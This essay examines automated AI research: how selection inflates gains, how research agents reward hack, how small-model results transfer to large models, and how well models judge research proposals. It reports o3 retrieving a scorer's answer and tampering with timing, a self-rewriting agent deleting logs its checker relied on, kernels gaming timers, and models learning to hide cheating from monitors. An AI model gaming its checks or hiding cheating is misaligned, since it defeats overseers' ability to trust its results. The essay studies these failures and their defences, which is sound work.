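If true gains and measurement errors have equal variances, the standard deviation of measured gains is √2, or about 1.41, times that of true gains. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The idea with the highest measured gain out of 100 will therefore show an average gain of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5 standard deviations of true gain, but its true gain will average about 1.8. With perfect measurement, the chosen idea's true gain would average about 2.5.

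The table extends this to other numbers of ideas. In its last column, each idea also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a scoring error that adds 20 to its measured gain.

| Ideas tested | Measured gain of the winner | True gain of the winner | True gain with the rare scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Without the scoring error, a larger search still finds better ideas, though their scores overstate their merit more. With the error, testing 1,000 ideas gives a worse result than testing 100, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 triggers the error and is then selected regardless of its merit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on how likely very large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak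 when over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

A researcher who tries ten ideas would encounter the scoring error in about 1% of projects. Ordinary false positives also become more common as more changes are tested. If a useless change has a 1% chance of passing as an improvement, a researcher who tests ten useless changes has about a 10% chance of accepting at least one, while a system that tests 700 will accept about seven. The researcher can also examine all ten results closely, but hardly anyone would read 700 logs.

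Experiments with coding agents show a similar pattern. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of attempts by three leading models to improve code through repeated testing. It counts an attempt as reward hacking if the score visible to the agent improved but performance on separate, more realistic tasks didn't. The share of such attempts rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

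*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, suggests that the regressional effect is the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. In the model above, this means halving every measured gain. Halving removes the inflation from the laboratory's estimate, but if all the measurements are equally noisy, it leaves their order unchanged, so the same idea wins. AIDE², the system that rewrites its own research agent, produced a correction with the same weakness. To avoid picking a candidate that scored well by luck, its final agent lowers any score that lies far from the median of the top candidates. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed this rule on past runs, it never changed which candidate the agent chose.

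### Agents that cheat on research tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of METR's tasks. On RE-Bench, the set of seven research-engineering problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30% of runs or more. On one of these problems, o3 eventually cheated in every run. In one kernel task, its program retrieved the scorer's precomputed answer and interfered with the timing, so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

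METR suspects that models cheated more on RE-Bench because they could read the whole scoring function. This made the function easier to bypass and may have given them the idea of bypassing it. Harder problems and different agent software may also have contributed. Hiding the scoring function completely would be awkward in real research, since an agent has to know what an experiment measures to design a good one.

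o3 apparently understood that the user didn't want it to cheat. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still planned to cheat in most runs, and did so in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research. METR's tests don't reward the model for its score, so o3 probably learned the habit from similar tasks in training.

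METR suggests that reward hacking might hold back the automation of safety work more than the automation of AI R&D in general, because alignment research has weaker metrics than capabilities research, which has fairly robust ones such as loss and running time.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that rewrites its own code. They asked it to fix a fault in which the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, invented the results of programs it had never run. An automatic check scored each version of the agent from 0 to 2. One version reduced the fault and scored 1.67. Another still had the fault but scored a perfect 2 after only two rewrites, because it had removed the log entries the check relied on, despite instructions not to change them.

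Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent while it rewrote itself. Cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible, so hiding it reduced cheating but didn't prevent it. They caught this case because they looked at the change, but a process that simply kept the highest-scoring agent would have kept the cheat.

### False speed-ups in GPU code

Kernel design is among the most checkable work in AI R&D, yet false speed-ups are common. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up kernels in isolation, then put those kernels into the training code of three kinds of model. They counted a speed-up as false if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its advantage. AIDE²'s starting agent had false speed-ups in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and model. The rate fell to 39% for an agent from the middle of the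 run and 32% for the final agent. It was 39% for the agent that Weco's staff had built.

The fall is encouraging because nobody selected the agents for it. But the final agent and the human-built one differ by only three of the 38 combinations, which could easily be chance. The measure also includes kernels that disappoint without any cheating by the agent, since a kernel can be fast alone but slow in a full program where other operations compete for the same memory.

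Other tests found higher rates. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, 73.8% of kernel optimisations improved the visible score without improving performance on the realistic tasks. The figure was 46.8% for a set of programming contest problems. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a benchmark for speeding up real software, where up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests missed.

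The tricks vary. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) lists agents that moved work to where the timer didn't count it, or reused a result from the correctness check during timing. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, reports exploits in a live competition whose evaluation code was public, including manipulated timers and physically impossible scores. Similar behaviour appears when speed is a training reward. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that the model sometimes called the existing routine instead of writing a new one, or ran a new kernel and ignored its output.

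Many of these tricks are obvious to an expert who reads the code, and some results look suspicious even before anyone reads it. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that appeared to be 104 times as fast but was reading meaningless data. It passed the company's checks until staff added a test that the kernel behaves the same way on every run. A false gain of 3% would be much harder to notice.

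### Benchmarks that wear out

Reusing a test can make its results misleading even if every score is correct, because the highest of many scores on the same questions is partly luck and so exaggerates how good that model is. The exaggeration is smaller when models come from similar training recipes, because they tend to fail on the same questions, but a laboratory can still pick one recipe as the best when all of them are equally good.

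Benchmark answers also leak to the models being tested. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of bugs from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, called it increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro has a leak too, because its bugs already have published fixes. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an audit by the coding company Cursor found that 63% of the successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting had retrieved the known fix. Scores fell sharply when Cursor closed off the project's history and restricted internet access.

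Fresh data can solve both problems, but only if the agent can't look up the answers. Loss is easier to protect than a benchmark, because people write new text every day and it needs no answer key. A laboratory could measure the loss of its final candidates on text that appeared after the search began.

Tests can also be flawed from the start. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a command-line terminal. Leading models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) knowing only the task description. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes the opposite error, in which tests written for one particular fix can reject other correct solutions.

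### Code that passes the tests but isn't usable

Even when an agent earns a good score without cheating, the score can measure too little. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects said they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. An earlier METR study found the same kind of problem on 18 tasks.

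METR doesn't interpret this as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and unlike human contributors they couldn't revise their work after feedback. The result still matters for automated research, where hundreds of later experiments may build on the same code, and neither loss nor running time penalises code that is hard to modify.

### Research loops that drift

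Errors matter more when each experiment builds on the last. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a noisy grade could make AIDE² accept a worse agent, which later rewrites would build on. A grade that is high by luck also raises the score that later rewrites must beat, so the search may reject real improvements. AIDE² rejected some rewrites that scored only 0.004 to 0.007 below the best agent, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

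An automated research loop can also drift from its original question even when every measurement is accurate. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, automated loops tend to make small improvements on whatever metric they optimise instead of testing the hypotheses behind the experiments. A loop set up to find out why a robot fails on unfamiliar ground might spend its time tuning settings that slightly improve the robot's average score.

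The system in that paper studies how simulated four-legged robots learn to navigate. It records each experiment's prediction and outcome together in an unalterable log, so it can't reinterpret a failed prediction as a success. The system disproved one of its own hypotheses, returned to an abandoned approach and found a previously unnoticed bottleneck. But it also uses a stored account of the user's research taste for subjective judgments, so these successes don't show how much the fixed predictions helped. Fixing predictions also doesn't prevent a faulty scorer from confirming them.

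### Hidden tests

Tests that the agent can't see are the most common defence. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 30 programs, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden ones combined the same features. For a database, for example, a visible test might check sorting or grouping, and a hidden one might require both in one query.

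All the models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the search method used with it. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One program meant to be a compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but longer searches didn't reliably close them. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although some of it probably comes from ordinary bugs.

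*EvilGenie* (2025) found much less benefit from hidden tests. They added little to the detection of cheating, while a language model acting as judge worked very well in clear cases. The two results are compatible because *EvilGenie* tried to identify cheating, while *SpecBench* measured whether the programs worked. Hidden tests seem most useful when they check something the visible tests leave out.

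AIDE² provides some of the best evidence that hidden scores can guide a long search, since its gains carried over to outside benchmarks. But the outer loop selected on the same hidden score through 99 rewrites, so by the end only the outside benchmarks could provide a fully independent measure.

### Repeating experiments and repairing the scorer

Repeating runs reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a consistent flaw in the scorer. If a laboratory reruns the best of 100 ideas in the earlier example, the second measurement will average 1.8 instead of 3.5. This exposes the exaggeration but doesn't find a better idea, so it is more useful to repeat runs before making the final choice. With 400 runs, testing 400 ideas once each yields a winner worth about 2.1, and testing 100 ideas four times each yields about 2.2. Testing 200 ideas once and then the top 20 another ten times yields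 roughly 2.5. This last design does best because it uses few runs on bad ideas and many on promising ones.

The obvious remedy for such flaws is to repair the scorer. *SOL-ExecBench* uses random inputs in several correctness trials and clears stored data before each timing. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* adds more varied random tests and corrects problem sizes that had made some kernels trivial. Zhong and colleagues automate the repairs with a loop in which one side attacks the scorer and the other fixes the weaknesses.

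Instructions alone are a weak safeguard, as METR's tests of o3 showed. For kernel tasks, *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes a combination of code inspection, isolation from the reference answers and instructions not to cheat, but it doesn't count the instructions as enforcement. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, asking agents to criticise their own work cut false kernel gains by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it brought no consistent improvement on the contest problems and made cheating more common in some settings.

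METR warns that if a model is punished in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. This sometimes happened in OpenAI work that METR cites. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scorer and then fixing them. This is harder, but it removes the reward for cheating without encouraging the model to hide it.

### Do human researchers have the same faults?

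Human researchers also report their luckiest runs, compare new methods with badly tuned old ones and optimise for familiar benchmarks. Machine learning has advanced anyway, which is a good reason to doubt that Goodhart effects will stop automated research. Many of the gains from automated research are real. For example, those from Karpathy's autoresearch carried over to a larger model.

Outright cheating seems to be less common among people than among models, at least under test conditions. *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes 71 attempts by 61 experts at the RE-Bench problems. METR pays its human participants for high scores, but across its tasks it knew of only one who had exploited a task the way models do. METR says people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that it occasionally sees this. People might exploit the scorer more often if they couldn't cheat in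 these easier ways.

The larger difference is scale. When a human team misreads a result, a colleague usually has weeks to question it or fail to reproduce it. An automated loop can build a hundred experiments on the same mistake overnight. Automation also makes some of the remedies easier, because software can do the tedious work of rerunning the top candidates and recording every failure. Published human research usually leaves out most of the failed attempts, so readers can't tell whether a result is the best of three ideas or the best of 300, which they need to know to judge how much of the gain was luck.

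## Do cheap small experiments predict what works in large models?

Large runs cost too much to use as training rewards, so a reward for AI research has to come from small runs. That reward is useful only if ideas that improve small models also improve large ones. Transfer, the share of a gain that remains at large scale, varies a lot. The improvements from Karpathy's autoresearch carried over to a somewhat larger model, but Anthropic saw no clear gain when it tried the weak-to-strong method in its production system.

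### Scaling laws and crossing curves

Researchers predict large runs from small ones with scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as models, data and compute grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler notation is:

**L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b**

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other values from experiments. *E* is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Training compute *C* is proportional to *N* × *D*. If a laboratory divides its compute between model size and data in the best way, the formula becomes:

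**L = E + K / C^α, where α = ab / (a + b)**

For example, if *a* and *b* are both 0.3, α is 0.15, and ten times as much compute removes about 29% of the loss above *E*.

Two methods can differ in both *K* and α, so their curves can cross. The numbers in this table are invented. Both methods have *E* = 1.8, but A has *K* = 1.5 and α = 0.10, while B has *K* = 1.7 and α = 0.12.

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss with A | Loss with B |
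|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.300 | 3.500 |
| 10 | 2.991 | 3.090 |
| 100 | 2.746 | 2.778 |
| 10,000 | 2.397 | 2.363 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.177 | 2.124 |

B has a higher loss than A in every small comparison, but a lower loss once compute exceeds about 520. At a compute of one million, A would need 4.5 times as much compute to match B's loss. An AI rewarded for the lowest loss in the smallest run would learn to propose A.

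Running both methods at 1, 10 and 100 would show B's disadvantage shrinking from 0.200 to 0.098 to 0.032, which suggests that B might overtake A at larger scales. For each method, these three runs use about 0.01% as much compute as one run at a million. They wouldn't reliably show where the curves cross, though, because changing B's α from 0.12 to 0.11 would move the crossing from about 520 to about 270,000.

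*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that unfiltered text went from the worst choice of training data to the best as compute increased. The study compared a sample of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. With a model of 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to beat four of the five filtered versions, however long training lasted, but with models of 330 million or more it eventually beat all five. An agent that experimented only on the smallest model would have concluded that filtering was better and seen no sign of the reversal.

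For current models, that agent would probably still be right. Mohri and colleagues project that training on the whole archive would beat training on data from one common filter only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They extrapolate a long way, from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to an archive of 240 trillion.

### Tuning the small models

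Some apparent failures of transfer come from poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations a law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate.

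Small models need this much tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But small runs use very little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses about as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

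Lourie and colleagues then tried their approach on where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. These layers keep the model's internal numbers in a stable range, and they can come before or after the main operations in each block. The field had taken nearly three years to settle which was better. Lourie and colleagues used about 1,500 small runs, which together took as much compute as four or five runs with a billion parameters. The results favoured putting the layers before the main operations, as the field now does.

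This is encouraging, but the researchers had to use judgment. When they estimated *E* separately for each design, the curves predicted that the other design would eventually reach a lower loss. They discounted this because estimates of *E* from small models vary widely from one sample of runs to another. A program that chose the lowest extrapolated loss would have picked the design the field abandoned. The researchers also knew the accepted answer in advance, so this is weaker evidence than a blind prediction.

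### Do faster optimisers stay faster?

The best settings also change with model size. A widely used remedy, muP (maximal update parametrisation), adjusts the initial weights and learning rates so that one training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount in narrow and wide networks. With the Adam optimiser, this means halving a layer's learning rate when its width doubles. A laboratory can then tune a small model and reuse the settings in a larger one.

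In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much correct hyperparameter scaling matters for Muon, the optimiser that replaced Adam in the NanoGPT speedrun. With correct scaling, Muon and two related optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, a standard version of Adam, in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared as models grew.

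*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer even with careful tuning. The best speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Muon did best with smaller amounts of training text per parameter, but two other optimisers did better with much more. The study also shows how easily a weak baseline can create a false gain. Tuning only the learning rate made a widely copied AdamW recipe up to twice as fast, a speed-up as large as those claimed for many new optimisers.

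A third comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), found that one version of Muon got worse as models grew while another stayed consistent. These studies disagree about how much of the gain remains after a roughly tenfold increase in size. But Muon was a real improvement, and a variant has since been used to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. A reward based on small runs would have favored a good idea here, though it might have greatly overstated the benefit.

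That benefit is hard to measure precisely because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated compute.

### Choosing data with proxy models

Companies also use small models, known as proxy models, to choose training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers trained small models on an equal mix of their previous data and a new source. They looked at benchmark performance and at sudden jumps in the loss, which helped them find bad data.

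Developers rarely learn whether the data they rejected would have been better in the large model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on each of 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters. For about 80% of pairs of datasets, the one that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at a billion. Eight methods that fitted curves across several sizes predicted the better dataset no more accurately than comparing results at a single small size with the same compute.

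An accuracy of 80% would be quite useful in a search. If performance at both sizes follows a bell curve, 80% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. Choosing the dataset that did best in the small models would then give about 81% of the advantage of a perfect choice. Small models may be less predictive in automated research, because rival ideas often differ by less than these datasets do and the final model may be thousands of times larger than the proxy, instead of seven times.

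How a small model is trained also affects how well it predicts results in larger ones. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 datasets using 125-million-parameter models, then compared the ranking with one from billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. When the small models were trained at an ordinary learning rate, many datasets ranked differently at the two sizes. In one comparison, slightly raising the learning rate changed which dataset performed better, even though the model size stayed the same.

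Training the small models at a tiny learning rate raised the correlation between their ranking of the datasets and the large models' ranking above 0.95. Each dataset has its own best learning rate, so a single ordinary rate favours some of them. At a tiny rate, the ranking depends mostly on whether training on a dataset moves the model in a direction that lowers the validation loss. The small models end up badly undertrained, but they are only used to rank the datasets.

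*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also supports the use of proxies. Models with 760 million parameters did much better when trained on data that a proxy had selected than on random data, even if the proxy had only 125 million parameters.

### How much past progress depended on scale

According to one influential estimate, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that reduction by removing improvements from small models and measuring what was lost. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain a factor of less than 100.

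They attribute most of the difference to gains that grow with scale. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, an older type of network, to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. That switch and one other change account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. No model in these experiments had more than 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is uncertain.

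Small experiments would still have identified the transformer as an improvement, because it was well ahead even in the easiest comparison, but they would have understated its value. The other change is a better example of small experiments being misleading. In 2020, researchers concluded from small models that a growing compute budget should go mostly into more parameters. A 2022 study found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. The two rules gave similar results at the sizes tested in 2020 but diverged at larger ones, and developers trained several large models on too little text.

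Gains found separately also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from changes one at a time, and multiplying these gains predicts a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave a factor of 7.9. An automated system that collects hundreds of small improvements therefore also has to test them in combination.

Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse but large models better. If researchers discard whatever fails in small models, they will never find out how many such algorithms exist.

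### What small models can't show

Small models reveal little about tasks they almost never complete. If a problem takes 20 steps and a small model gets each step right 70% of the time, it will solve 0.08% of such problems. A training method that raises the rate per step to 75% would increase this to 0.3%, and a test with 500 problems would hardly show the difference. In a large model, going from 90% to 95% per step would raise the success rate from 12% to 36%.

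Researchers can detect some of this hidden progress by measuring probabilities instead of counting correct answers. With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could use 0.01% of the compute to predict which dataset would produce the better billion-parameter model. Their predictions were right more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two in programming. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) scores small models by the probability they assign to a stronger model's reasoning, with more weight on the parts to which the stronger model gave high probability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also ranks datasets without running the final benchmarks on the small models. These methods can't reveal an ability that nobody expects, because researchers have to know which ability to look for.

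When researchers change a model's architecture but not its training data, the loss reflects many abilities at once. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if their architectures differ. When the data changes, models with the same loss may have different abilities, and Lourie's earlier work found that only 39% of benchmark tasks improve predictably with scale. Small experiments are therefore less informative about data than about architecture.

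That is a serious limitation, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports this with a comparison of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. It warns, however, against concluding that work on models was unimportant.

### Can AI learn which results transfer?

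Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats the transfer of results from small models to large ones as a crux in whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion. If important ideas show their value only in large models, automated researchers will need much more compute to find them.

AI might learn to predict which small results will hold in large models. Each large run provides evidence about which ones did, and an AI could study every run a company has done. In a conversation quoted in *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes*, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas gives this kind of information as a reason to keep training large models instead of spending all the compute on small experiments. The AI wouldn't need a theory of why some results transfer, since, as Patel argues, companies mainly care whether a training recipe works.

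But a company completes few large runs. If it scaled up ten ideas separately and eight worked, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. In practice it would learn less, because a large run usually combines many changes. If a run with 20 changes does slightly worse than predicted, the company can't tell whether one change failed badly or each helped slightly less than expected. Estimating each effect separately would take at least 20 large runs. The company also gets no evidence about whether the ideas it rejected earlier would have worked at large scale.

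Medium-sized models could supply much of the missing evidence. The 25 datasets in *DataDecide* form 300 pairs, and each pair tests whether a result from a small model held in a larger one. An AI could practise predicting which results carry over from 10 million to 100 million parameters, then from 100 million to a billion, and a program could score its predictions. If compute grows with the square of model size, 100 runs with a billion parameters use 1% as much compute as one run with 100 billion.

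This training would help most with problems that occur at every model size, such as badly scaled learning rates. It would help much less with abilities or failures that first appear in the largest models, so somebody would still have to decide which ideas get a full-scale test. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert doubts that companies will set aside billions of dollars of compute for AI systems to run such experiments from start to finish.

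## How good is AI judgment about what to research?

Choosing which ideas deserve a large run takes research taste, because the choice comes before the results. On the few tests that exist, AI models mostly do worse at this than experienced researchers. The tests are small, though, and none has a reliable answer key. Researchers who compare the same two proposals disagree so often that it is hard to say what a good score would be.

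### The next step in an investigation

Anthropic tested Claude's judgment using records of its own research sessions from January to March 2026. In these sessions, researchers and Claude worked on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. Anthropic found a moment in each session when the researcher took a direction that led the work off course for a while. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

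Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the improvement is probably real.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, according to a note to the essay.

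Suppose every decision in a session resembled one of these two sets, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons on detours and 20% on the other decisions. If 10% of the researchers' decisions were detours, it would win about 24% of comparisons overall. It would win half only if 68% were detours.

Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge favoured Claude's answers, and the 20% result rules out a strong preference. It doesn't rule out hindsight bias, because the judge knew where the researcher's step had led, but nobody ever tried the model's step. Suppose a training run crashes, and there is a 70% chance that the cause is a memory error and a 30% chance that it is a faulty chip. If both are equally easy to check, the researcher should check the memory first. In 30% of such crashes the chip will be at fault, and Anthropic selected cases like these for the first set. A model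 that suggested checking the chip would be judged better than the researcher in all of them, even though its advice would usually be worse. In the second set, hindsight works against the model, because the judge knew that the researcher's step had gone well.

The decisions were also small. Someone had already decided that the crash or the low score was worth investigating, and it would be fairly clear when the problem was solved. Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a chain of such decisions, which is a good reason to measure them. It also suggests that AI systems may learn research taste as they learned to explain why a joke is funny, after failing at it for a time. That may be right, but making better choices within an investigation is only modest evidence that a model could choose what to investigate.

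### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic's research fellowship, comes closer to the task of choosing a project. It tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 93 proposals by human researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have motivated them. They added some questions of their own, filtered the list, and had Claude write 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. One proposal was to study whether an AI is better at evading monitoring software when it can observe that software, for instance by noticing delays.

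Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher scored them at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both scores. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. These rules, along with a limit on how often any proposal could appear, left 92 pairs.

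The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the worst models about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. They compared each preference with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who gave it. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the two scores could come from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

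Even the 60% may be partly luck. Someone who guessed on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 5.2 points. If all 19 models in the comparison had guessed independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average. The effect of extra reasoning is better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

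Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance at judging research proposals, although both are among the best models on general tests of agents. The training that made them good at agent tasks did not noticeably improve their judgment of proposals, which gives some support to the objection about open-ended work.

Some of the errors look correctable. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is much worse than guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, even though the instructions asked them not to. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points. Eighteen pairs is very few,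 but a consistent bias like this should be easier to correct than a lack of judgment.

Other faults may be harder to correct. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Examples of researchers' preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. The models often learned shortcuts from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

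### How much researchers agree

Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement across all their revised preferences was 49%. Agreement rose only where a researcher was strongly confident, from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. Researchers were strongly confident in 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. TASTE therefore consists of unusually clear cases, and the human lead of 17 points applies only to those.

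A simple model shows what such agreement rates imply about the researchers' accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability *q*. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

**agreement = q² + (1 − q)²**

| Preferences compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
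| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 87% |

On these assumptions, 13% of the answers in TASTE are wrong, so a model with perfect judgment would score 87%. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it picked the better proposal 64% of the time.

The assumption of independence is probably too generous, because researchers in the same small field read the same papers and share some of the same mistakes. When they share a mistake, a model that avoids it loses points. A benchmark of this kind can show at most that a model judges as well as an experienced researcher.

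Polling more researchers would make the answers more reliable but take more of their time. If single researchers are right 62% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of about 27 would be right 90% of the time. The researchers in the study had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. At that pace, a vote of 27 researchers on one pair would take more than five hours of expert time in total. Six minutes is also very little for a decision that could commit someone to months of work, so 77% may understate how well researchers can judge proposals when they take their time.

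Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful preparation would prevent many of these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments could eventually settle these. But 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. Experiments wouldn't settle those disagreements, and a model trained to predict one side's choices would reproduce that side's priorities.

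### Citations as a measure of taste

Citations can be used to test AI judgment without a panel of experts. Baig and colleagues cite one such test, TastyBench, which asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on RL for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and kept only the 38 that presented new algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning. A language model summarised each paper's central idea without its results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs to produce a ranking that could be checked against the papers' average monthly citations over their first 15 months.

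Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly at predicting citations, and giving them longer summaries made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did only moderately well even when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. Its ranking then had a correlation of 0.525 with the true one.

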